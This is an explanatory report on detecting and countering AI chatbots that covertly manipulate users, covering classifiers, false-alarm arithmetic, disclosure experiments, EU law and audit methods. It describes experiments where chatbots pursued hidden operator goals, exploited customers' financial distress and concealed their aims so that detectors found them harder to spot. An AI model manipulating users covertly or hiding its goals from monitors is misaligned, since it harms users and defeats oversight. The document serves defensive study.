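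These results fit the low detection scores in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and the finding that no analyst suspected their agent had an assigned position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely as other people to be deceived by it. This is consistent with the good results for people who write with AI every day, because recognising AI-written prose is a different skill from recognising the aim behind it.

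### How software marks tactics

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can look for tactics directly. The one that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. After each exchange, the program sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a second language model.
2. The second model has instructions that define five patterns: hollow flattery, a lopsided description of two options, a claim to human feelings or memories, an unrequested topic presented as if it followed naturally, and harmful or false advice.
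3. The model compares the exchange with these definitions and names any pattern it finds.
4. If it names one, an animated dog beside the chat barks and shows the user a warning.

With its definition of an unrequested topic, this classifier might flag a clumsy remark about basic income. It would probably miss a remark that suited the conversation, which is the kind the hidden instruction specified in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. Because the classifier judges one exchange at a time, it also cannot detect that a chatbot keeps returning to the same policy.

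Researchers test classifiers against labels that people have assigned, so a classifier is hard to judge when people disagree. They usually measure agreement with kappa (κ), which allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. For 90.7% of messages in the Paris and presentation chats, two coders agreed on whether any pattern was present. Since most messages contained no pattern, the coders would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so κ is (0.907 − 0.57) ÷ 0.43, or about 0.78.

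Other researchers asked harder questions. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled dialogues from reality television. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues labelled replies from an AI adviser with a harmful hidden goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues studied customer-service assistants whose operators had given them something to sell.

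| Conversations | What people had to decide | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Does the reply steer the customer towards the operator's option? | 0.90 |
| Trip and presentation planning | Does the message contain one of five defined patterns? | 0.78 |
| Customer service | Does the reply use the customer's situation as pressure? | 0.69 |
| Reality television | Does the dialogue contain any mental manipulation? | 0.43 |
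| AI adviser with a hidden goal | Which tactics and hidden incentives does the reply use? | 0.35 to 0.49 |

People agree well about whether a reply pushes an option, but much less about whether the push is manipulative or which tactic it uses. The students found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to label. When Smith and colleagues tried a language-model classifier, its agreement with their labels was only 0.01 to 0.11. They dropped it and instead built a warning tool that read the manipulative adviser's plan, which an ordinary user could not see.

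The judges in some benchmarks have a similar advantage over real users. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10 in each of 13,000 conversations. The judge could read each model's private reasoning as well as its replies, so it might detect an aim that the replies concealed.

Jiang and colleagues gave their detectors only what an outsider would see. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it presented the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher. They repeated this method with 15 models and 540 scenarios, always assigning a goal that conflicted with the model's own recommendation. Fourteen models pushed the operator's choice,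 and 12 of those used a customer's distress or money worries to do so.

The detectors then had to separate pushes that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Guessing would be right half the time, and general-purpose language models were right at most 62% of the time. Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled replies reached 79%, or 83% if they could also read the customer's message. They missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because a kind reply also mentions the customer's troubles.

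It was harder to tell whether the operator had ordered the push. The researchers in effect gave the detectors pairs of pushes, one ordered by the operator and one the model had made unprompted. When the operator's instructions stated the goal openly, detectors ranked the ordered push as more suspicious about 94% of the time. When the instructions also told the model to hide the goal, this fell to between 53% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Two human raters did little better, correctly identifying 56% and 66% of 50 such replies.

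The detectors could still recognise exploitation in these replies, so hiding the goal concealed who was responsible more than it concealed the pressure. Training on a mixture of styles that included hidden goals raised the 53% figure to 84%, which suggests that a prepared auditor could undo much of the effect of hiding the goal. But an assistant that influences people by selecting which true facts to present may use no recognisable tactic, in which case this kind of classifier could not detect the influence.

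### Finding accounts that act together

Someone who runs 50 fake accounts leaves traces that can't be seen in any single message. Platforms can record when each account posts, which internet addresses and devices it uses, and how closely its text matches that of other accounts. Software can then compare the accounts in pairs and link any two that match more often than unrelated people's accounts would. Human investigators examine groups of accounts with many links.

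Investigators can compare when accounts post. Suppose two unrelated people each post 20 times a day at random minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so they will post in the same minute about 20 × 20 ÷ 1,440 = 0.28 times a day, or about eight times a month. Two accounts that coincide 100 times a month almost certainly have something in common. They might only support the same football team, since fans all post when someone scores, so investigators also look for other signs, such as a shared device.

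Software can find repeated text by breaking posts into short runs of words and counting how many runs two posts share. This works well on copied slogans but fails when a language model words the same claim in many different ways. Software can compare the meaning of posts instead, but then posts by sincere supporters of a cause will also look alike. An AI can also give each account its own personality and posting hours, which weakens the evidence from timing.

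Language models help a campaign vary its text much more than they help it hide shared infrastructure. Fifty convincing accounts still need separate internet addresses, devices and often phone numbers, and each account adds to the cost. Reddit's spam filters caught most of the accounts in the Zurich experiment, so varied text alone does not protect a campaign.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This figure is weak reassurance because it excludes AI content that nobody recognised.

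None of these methods helps against a company that manipulates people through its own chatbot. The company has no fake accounts to find, and the chatbot's conversations would share the same infrastructure even if the company manipulated no one.

### Measuring whether views have moved

A change in people's views is the most direct sign of influence, but views also change for other reasons. Researchers can use a control group to measure the average effect of a conversation with an AI, but not its effect on a particular person, because nobody knows what that person would have believed without the conversation.

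Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether software could detect influence from a conversation alone. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot. In most of the experimental groups, the chatbot had a hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then analysed the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion.

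Judgements about whether a reply was deceptive or used a manipulative tactic had almost no relation to how much people changed their minds. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness was reliably linked to the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that frequent manipulation does not consistently succeed.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's typical error was 20 points. The changes varied by about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been only slightly less accurate. Shen and colleagues also gave the models each person's original rating, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

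Yue and colleagues report a much stronger relationship, a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation scores and users' resistance. However, a language model played the users, so the results from real people are better evidence about how people respond. The correlation also compares averages across many conversations, which hides most of the variation between them.

A tactic detector can therefore show that a company treated its customers badly without showing that it changed their minds. The detector can also miss influence that works through many ordinary claims, as in the political experiments.

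### Why most alarms could be false

As with users' complaints, most of a classifier's alarms will be false if manipulation is rare, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of innocent conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative and the classifier catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of its alarms that are correct is

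95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

An investigator would have to read more than 50 flagged conversations to find one real case. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one innocent conversation in 1,000.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged conversations, it keeps about 90 of the 95 real cases and 250 of the 4,995 false ones, so about 27% of the remaining alarms are correct. A third such check would raise this to about 87%. But each check also misses some real cases, and after three the system has missed about 14 of the original 100.

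Two classifiers may well make the same mistakes, though. If half of the first classifier's false alarms are warm, sympathetic replies that the second also mistakes for manipulation, about 2,620 false alarms remain after the second check, and only about 3% of all remaining alarms are correct. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the operator's instructions, or a human reviewer who has not seen the first verdict.

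*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations in two stages. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest. The small model also discarded just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The larger model's rating was within one severity level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but this standard is lenient because it counts neighbouring levels as agreement.

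The rate of manipulation matters less for comparing services than for judging single conversations. In the eight-week field experiment, 3.4% of the conversations in the hidden-instruction group mentioned basic income. If those conversations counted as manipulative, a classifier with the error rates above would flag about 8.1% of that service's conversations, compared with 5% for a service with no manipulation. With 2,000 conversations from each, that is about 161 flags against 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The comparison works only if the classifier has the same false alarm rate on both services. If it does, an auditor can use it to choose which company to test repeatedly, even though it is too unreliable to support an accusation based on a single conversation.

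### Producing manipulation in order to recognise it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why detection is difficult. Manipulation has no settled definition, and monitors need access to an AI's output, much of which is private. Test material also becomes outdated. The report cites a study in which tools for spotting fake images and video did about 50% worse on fakes in circulation than on the usual test sets. Training a model to be truthful can instead reward deception too subtle for the trainers to catch.

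One response to outdated tests is to have AI systems produce new manipulation under controlled conditions. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes training a "persuader" to convince people of statements that researchers know to be true or false. The persuader may manipulate people if that works, but it stays in a secure environment. A second AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms people can understand. Smaller AIs then learn to recognise these techniques so they can monitor chatbots, warn users and help developers train other models not to manipulate.

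Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of models and would never release the persuader. The detectors would then have been exposed to the techniques a new model could invent before the public encountered them. The proposal also aims to find methods, such as careful deduction, that work much better for true claims than for false ones, and to train AI advisers to prefer those methods.

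The most serious objection is that the research would create the kind of manipulation it is meant to prevent. The proposal compares the work to "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it, and acknowledges that techniques could leak before defences were ready. Fraudsters, advertisers and political campaigns would want them. The techniques would also be hard to keep secret if the public had to learn to recognise them, and people may find them easier to use than to resist.

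Some techniques may also be impossible for people to understand. According to the proposal, discovering them would at least be a warning, but the method probably would not work against an AI far more intelligent than people. The proposed detectors would also miss an AI that harmed a group's reputation by leaving out the good things about it. Other tools might catch this, for example by measuring how favourably an AI writes about different groups.

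Another problem is that the persuader must practise on questions with known answers, such as questions about chemistry, so that researchers can check whether someone now believes a false statement. Some forms of manipulation may work only on questions that researchers can't check this way, such as whether a country should adopt a basic income.

The customer-service experiments are a small-scale test of the central idea, because Jiang and colleagues produced manipulation on purpose and trained detectors on it. When they left one kind of customer vulnerability out of the training, the detectors' score for ranking exploitative pushes above ordinary ones was 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering every kind. Training on some ways of hiding a goal helped detectors recognise others, but they still did clearly worse on a style they had not seen. The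 method therefore seems worth using for known and moderately new techniques. The case for using it on dangerous new ones is much weaker unless researchers can show that they would keep the techniques secure and that the defences would reach people before the techniques do.

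## Experiments on telling people that an AI is trying to influence them

People rarely notice covert influence on their own, so a simpler remedy might be to tell them about it. An AI label on the budget chatbot would tell the user only that she is talking to a machine. An intent notice would tell her that the chatbot has instructions to win her over to a basic income. Tactic tags would mark particular sentences and name the technique in each. Experiments in 2026 found that these disclosures have very different effects.

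### An AI label and an intent notice

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with an intent notice in a trial with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers picked 60 policies on which chatbots in an earlier study had been especially persuasive, so that a notice would have a sizeable effect to reduce.

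The control group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Union's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added intent notice, which named the policy the chatbot would promote, described its method and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The chatbot was not told which version each person had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

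| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Correctly recalled the disclosure | No disclosure to recall | 97.8% (the label) | 79.1% (the intent notice) |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

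After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the label changed the shift by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. Adding the intent notice cut the shift by about half, or 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies, but the statistical method pulls the estimates for single policies towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

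Some people missed the notice or forgot it. In a simpler analysis, the notice lowered the shift by 6.66 points and raised the share of people who remembered such a notice by 77.7 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those who remembered it was

6.66 ÷ 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points,

or about two-thirds of the original shift. The true figure may be lower, because someone can read a notice, become wary and later forget why.

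People who saw the intent notice kept engaging with the chatbot, writing slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 on average, against 3.0), and reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not reliably angrier.

The notice included several pieces of information, and learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may have reduced its influence the most. An operator whose chatbot had no such instructions might lose less influence by disclosing its aim. Some participants may also have reported less change than they felt because they didn't want to admit being swayed by a chatbot they now knew was trying to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

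Telling people that an AI is trying to influence them has not always worked this well. A warning and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably reduce the shopping chatbot's influence, and an AI that argued against conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much when they knew its aim. The notice in the British trial was more specific than the warning to shoppers because it named the exact position the chatbot would defend.

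The British chatbot spent the whole conversation on one policy, so even the control group had a fair idea of what it was doing. They scored 4.6 out of 7 on questions about whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade them. A user of the budget chatbot would learn more from an intent notice, but she would have to remember it for weeks, until the remark about basic income came up.

### Why the AI label made no difference

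Since 98% of the control group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, the label could inform at most 2% of people. Even if it had removed all the chatbot's influence on them, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25 points, far too little for the trial to detect. Almost 30% of the control group also remembered an AI label that had never appeared. The label was therefore redundant, and the trial cannot show how people would have reacted if they had believed the chatbot was human and then learned otherwise.

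Two earlier studies cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr come closer to answering that question. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when people thought they were talking to a human as when they thought they were talking to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2026 that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An older study of sponsored Facebook posts, by Boerman and colleagues in 2017, suggests why telling people about an intent to persuade can have more effect. Disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals a persuasive purpose they had not recognised, but has little effect when that purpose is already obvious.

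People can often reasonably ignore whether a machine wrote an argument, because a statistic about rents is just as accurate when a machine cites it. Authorship matters much more when the message relies on the speaker's own life. An AI label would have discredited the Reddit account that posed as a rape victim, because no chatbot has had that experience. Labels are therefore useful against impersonation, even if they do little against ordinary arguments.

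### Tags that name a tactic during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed form of disclosure with an interface called DISARM. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. 250 people used the chatbot alone and 238 used it with DISARM. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

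After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also indicated whether the latest reply applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. From then on, a small tag appeared below each reply that used a tactic. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be working on them, and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics and incentives found so far.

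Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After adjustment for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

This result does not show that naming tactics works better than disclosing intent. DISARM did both, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part protected people. The opening notice alone might have provided much of the protection. The chatbot was also pushing bad advice, which people may find easier to reject than the accurate facts in the British trial.

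DISARM greatly reduced trust in the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it had good intentions was 3.5 with the interface and 5.0 without it. Ratings of its ethics were 1.8 points lower with the interface, but ratings of its ability were only 1.0 lower, so people mainly doubted its motives. Willingness to act on its advice was 3.2 with the interface and 4.2 without it. Yet both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final beliefs, which suggests that talking to a manipulative adviser can make people more confident even when they have been warned.

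The timing of the warning mattered too. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal and asked them to rate the advice again. People without DISARM now thought less of the advice, but they still rated it more helpful than people with DISARM did (4.1 against 3.3) and were more willing to follow it (3.6 against 2.8).

Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. About 40% contained no resistance, and users challenged what the chatbot said roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives. The 40% figure probably overstates how passive people were after the warning, because users sent about eight messages each and roughly three of those came before the warning appeared.

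The experiment did not measure how much effort the interface required. In 12 interviews about an early version, people found a detailed panel beside the chat overwhelming and rarely used it, but they liked short tags they could read without clicking. They also paid less attention to the disclosures when the manipulation was already obvious. A version for everyday use would have a harder task because, unlike DISARM, it could not read the chatbot's own plan.

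### Publishing prompts and adding context

Tarsney proposes going well beyond laws, such as one in California, that require a bot to identify itself. Under the proposal, which Tarsney calls "extreme transparency", AI-generated content would come with a record of the exact version of the model that wrote it, the prompt that produced it and the model's full, unedited output. A QR code could link to all three. Readers could then see whether an operator had asked for something misleading, or whether a campaign had quoted a trustworthy model selectively.

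The intent notice in the British trial nearly tested publishing the prompt, since it quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word. But it also summarised them in plain language and kept people on the page for ten seconds. If DISARM's early users would not work through a panel beside their chat, few people are likely to scan a code and read a long prompt. Tarsney suggests that software could read the records for them.

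Disclosing which model wrote a text could help expose a bias that came from training, which the prompt would not show. Observers could pool what they know about the model's behaviour, although frequent updates would leave them little time. Disclosure would also be hard to enforce. A few sentences can't hold a hidden watermark containing a long prompt, so Tarsney favours having AI companies keep records of what their models write. Investigators could compare suspicious content with those records, and companies could cut off customers who broke the rules. This could work while a few companies control the strongest models, but not for models that anyone can download.

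Tarsney also proposes building "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other AI systems write and add context for the reader. If an AI-written advertisement truthfully says that a car won a safety award, a defensive system could add that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation. To train such a system, researchers would have people study a question at length and record their conclusions. They would then reward the system for notes that moved other readers towards the same conclusions. Developers would need to do this only once for each generation of AI, but they would first need a model that rarely invents facts.

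Whoever ran a defensive system would gain a new way to influence people. Tarsney would support making such a system compulsory only with very strong assurance that its training was politically neutral, for example through feedback from a random sample of the population. Tarsney also finds annotating all AI-generated content less worrying than letting a government or large company choose which statements receive critical notes.

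A defensive system might succeed even against a more capable manipulator. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards the view they would hold after studying the evidence than away from it. An honest system can show them the evidence, while a liar has to keep all its lies consistent. Tarsney notes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, but accepts that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice.

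This advantage is much smaller when the manipulator uses only selected truths, because it has no lies to keep consistent. The advantage disappears when informed people would still disagree, as they might about whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per unit of cost. A defensive system could then do no more than present the best argument for the other option.

### Manipulators who do not disclose

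An intent notice requires somebody to admit the intent, and a covert manipulator does not want to. The British trial shows what an operator would lose by volunteering one. The notice halved the campaign's influence, and people who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a notice can mislead if the operator misreports its purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

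A legal duty would put pressure on companies whose staff and assets a court can reach. A hidden instruction would itself be evidence of an offence, and an engineer who reported it would no longer have to prove that it had changed anyone's mind. The duty would have little effect on fraudsters or foreign propagandists. It would also miss biases that arose unnoticed in training, because the operator would not know to declare them.

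Partial compliance with a disclosure law could help the operators who break it. Suppose that 10 of 100 chatbots secretly try to steer their users, so a user has reason to put the chance for any one of them at 10%. A new law then leads the operators of eight of the ten to disclose this. Of the 92 chatbots without a notice, only two, or about 2%, still try to steer users. A user who sees no notice can reasonably be less wary, which helps the two operators who broke the law.

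DISARM depends on the chatbot's own plan, which is a serious limitation because tactic tags and added context could avoid this problem. In principle, neither needs the manipulator's cooperation.

### Warnings that weaken true claims

Warnings can also make people reject good information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI fact-checking tools to examine 12,681 factual claims by their chatbot and rated 95.7% of them accurate. The intent notice had therefore halved the influence of mostly true statements. A health agency that used a chatbot to explain the benefits of a vaccine might lose a similar share of its influence if it disclosed its purpose. If the notice kept someone from a view she would have endorsed with full information, the notice itself would be deceptive by Tarsney's definition.

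Some of this discounting is reasonable, because a selection of accurate facts can still be one-sided. The same chatbot argued for 27 policies that lean Conservative and 23 that lean Labour. If it can find good facts for almost any position, finding some for one policy is weak evidence that the policy is wise. People who learn that they are hearing from an advocate should give its selection of facts less weight, but there is no obvious reason to reduce that weight by half.

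To find out whether a notice improves people's judgement, researchers would have to vary both the notice and the truth of the message. Suppose that without a notice, true messages move people 12 points and false ones move them 10. A notice that halves both effects, to 6 and 5, reduces the harm from false messages but also narrows the gap between true and false ones. A notice that reduced the effects to 10 and 3 would be far better, because people would have become more selective.

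Neither experiment can distinguish these outcomes, since the British chatbot was nearly always accurate and the chatbot in the DISARM experiment always had a harmful goal, which left no honest adviser for DISARM to flag by mistake. The DISARM experiment did find some sign that distrust can spread. By the end, DISARM users' belief that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart had fallen by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group.

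Added context has an advantage here over a warning because it can strengthen a message. A note confirming that a safety award is genuine and respected should make an advertisement citing the award more convincing, while a tag that reads "emotional pressure" can only make it less convincing.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains its four main duties:

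- Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must design them to tell people from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this duty now applies to them too.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions, or to sort people by biometric features, must inform the people exposed to it.
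- Organisations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

Article 50 covers the AI label but not intent notices or tactic tags. Even the notice about emotion recognition does not have to state the system's purpose. If Rosenberg's augmented-reality glasses read a man's emotions in order to sell him a car, Article 50 would entitle him to know that they were reading his emotions, but not why.

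The closest thing to an intent notice is in the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under these guidelines, an AI agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). This reveals the client but not the aim, though people may be able to infer the aim from the name if the client is, for example, a carmaker. The exception for obvious cases is also narrow, so a company cannot rely on the public's general awareness that chatbots exist. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the duty to identify an AI does not extend to recommendation systems, because they do not converse.

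The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) lists a lower risk of deception and manipulation among the benefits. That is plausible for deepfakes and machines that pose as people, but much less so for a chatbot that everyone recognises as one. The company in the opening example could satisfy Article 50's duty for chatbots by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" and still keep its hidden instruction, although the Act separately bans some manipulative systems.

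Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label, the sponsor's name and, if personal data was used to target them, an explanation of how the audience was chosen. The regulation does not cover chatbots. If it were extended to them and required disclosure of the aim as well as the sponsor, the company would have to tell the woman with the household budget that its chatbot was promoting a basic income.

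## Public audits of chatbots and recommendation systems

Unlike disclosure rules, audits do not depend on operators reporting their own aims, because auditors examine what a system tells people. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders who keep asking it the same questions could notice when its answers become more political.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes the basic audit method as repeatedly sending controlled questions to a system and analysing its answers, without inside knowledge of how it works.

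### Auditing the budget chatbot

Suppose auditors suspect that the budget chatbot is promoting a basic income. They invent users and write the kind of messages that real users send, such as requests for help with a rent increase or a job application. The chatbot in the field experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. If half the invented users support a basic income and half oppose it, such a chatbot's arguments for and against will roughly cancel out, and it will look balanced on average. The auditors should therefore count how often the chatbot brings up the policy, and examine the results for supporters and opponents separately.

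The auditors send each message many times, each time in a new conversation, because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. They also send it to a comparison system, such as an older version, a rival, or the same underlying model without the company's instructions. They run the two sets of conversations in a random order so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only one set. Someone who doesn't know which system wrote which answer then marks every mention of basic income. If the gap between the systems is larger than chance would explain, the auditors repeat the test over the following weeks to see whether it lasts.

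### How many conversations it takes

In the eight-week experiment, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the hidden-instruction group's conversations. If each of the auditors' conversations independently has a 3.4% chance of containing a mention, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is 0.966^*n*. For 87 conversations this is about 0.05, so the auditors would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention.

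One sighting proves little. Suppose an unmodified chatbot would mention basic income in 1% of the same conversations, simply because some questions lead there. In 87 conversations, this innocent chatbot would also produce at least one mention 58% of the time. The auditors need to show that the suspect chatbot's rate is higher, and for that they need a larger sample. A standard approximation for the number of conversations with each system is

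*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 3.4% and 1%, *n* is about 580.

The number of conversations auditors need depends heavily on how often an unmodified chatbot would mention the policy, which they have to measure or assume. If that rate is 2.5%, they need about 5,500 conversations with each system. Better questions reduce this number. If messages about rent and unemployment led the suspect chatbot to mention the policy 20% of the time and the unmodified one 5% of the time, about 75 conversations with each would be enough.

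Choosing such questions requires knowing which policy to look for. A team that doesn't suspect a particular policy might check the same conversations for 200 topics, but at the 5% level about ten topics would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the threshold by 200 corrects for this and raises the number of conversations needed from 580 to about 1,500 per system. Software can hold that many in an afternoon, so sample size is not the main obstacle to catching a chatbot that treats all its users alike.

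### Keeping a record

Auditors can't go back and put new questions to last month's version of a chatbot. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to question chatbots continuously, before anyone has a reason for suspicion. Their own system, AI Watchman, queries chatbots on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was refusing prompts about abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing does not establish a cause.

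*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier record of this kind. Researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 election questions almost daily for about four months in 2024.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with its own past answers has a big advantage on political topics, because auditors don't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. But this comparison cannot reveal a slant that was there from the start. To detect one, auditors need to compare the chatbot with another system, and a difference between the two does not show which is slanted.

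### Invented users and real ones

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) audited five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's election of early 2026. They sent the models 36,300 requests for voting advice from invented voters, who differed in gender, region and which policy position they mentioned, if any. Policy positions changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most 7 points for demographic details. When a voter said they opposed amending the constitution, a model was 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other left-wing parties took the same position. Because the auditors controlled everything about each voter, they could attribute these changes to the policy position with some confidence.

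Users don't ask a social media feed questions, so auditors test it by giving accounts different viewing histories and comparing what it shows each of them next. For example, one account might watch every sad video to the end while another watches at random. Results can also depend on location. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated accounts and proxy connections to audit four search engines and two language models before the European and American elections of 2024. They collected answers to about 4,360 queries from five EU countries and 15 US counties. In Europe, the search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past results or media coverage would predict. In the US, Google favoured topics that matter more to Republican voters, while the other search engines favoured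 Democratic ones.

Chatbots increasingly use what they remember about a person, but test accounts have no real past. Auditors can get around this by recruiting real users. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the four days before the November midterms. A browser extension put the same election questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read every answer and could hide private details before sharing it. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

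To separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation, the team measured the gap in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between two answers given under the same setting. The difference was 0.12 SD, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained a direct endorsement. The results are preliminary, and the average effect is small, but some individual changes were large. One Michigan Democrat received an answer that scored 0 without memory and one that scored −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate.

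Panels of volunteers are good at measuring what happens to most users, but they can easily miss manipulation aimed at only a few. If an operator steered one user in 100, a random panel of 160 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one steered user. If it steered one in 10,000, the chance would be below 2%.

### Access to internal records

Regulators can demand records that volunteers don't have. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order a very large platform to hand over data and explain how its algorithms work. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its main feed. The Commission was concerned that the feed could keep showing similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to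 people who had watched such videos before. A test account can show that this happens, while internal records can also show how many people it happened to and whether the company knew.

Assessors inside an AI company could read hidden instructions, search the training data, and test a model before its release. Inside access also helps with rare problems, such as the severe risks to people's beliefs that Anthropic found in about one conversation in 1,300. Even if such cases were equally common in conversations from test accounts, outside auditors would need almost 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. They would probably need many more, because invented users don't have real delusions or failing relationships to talk about.

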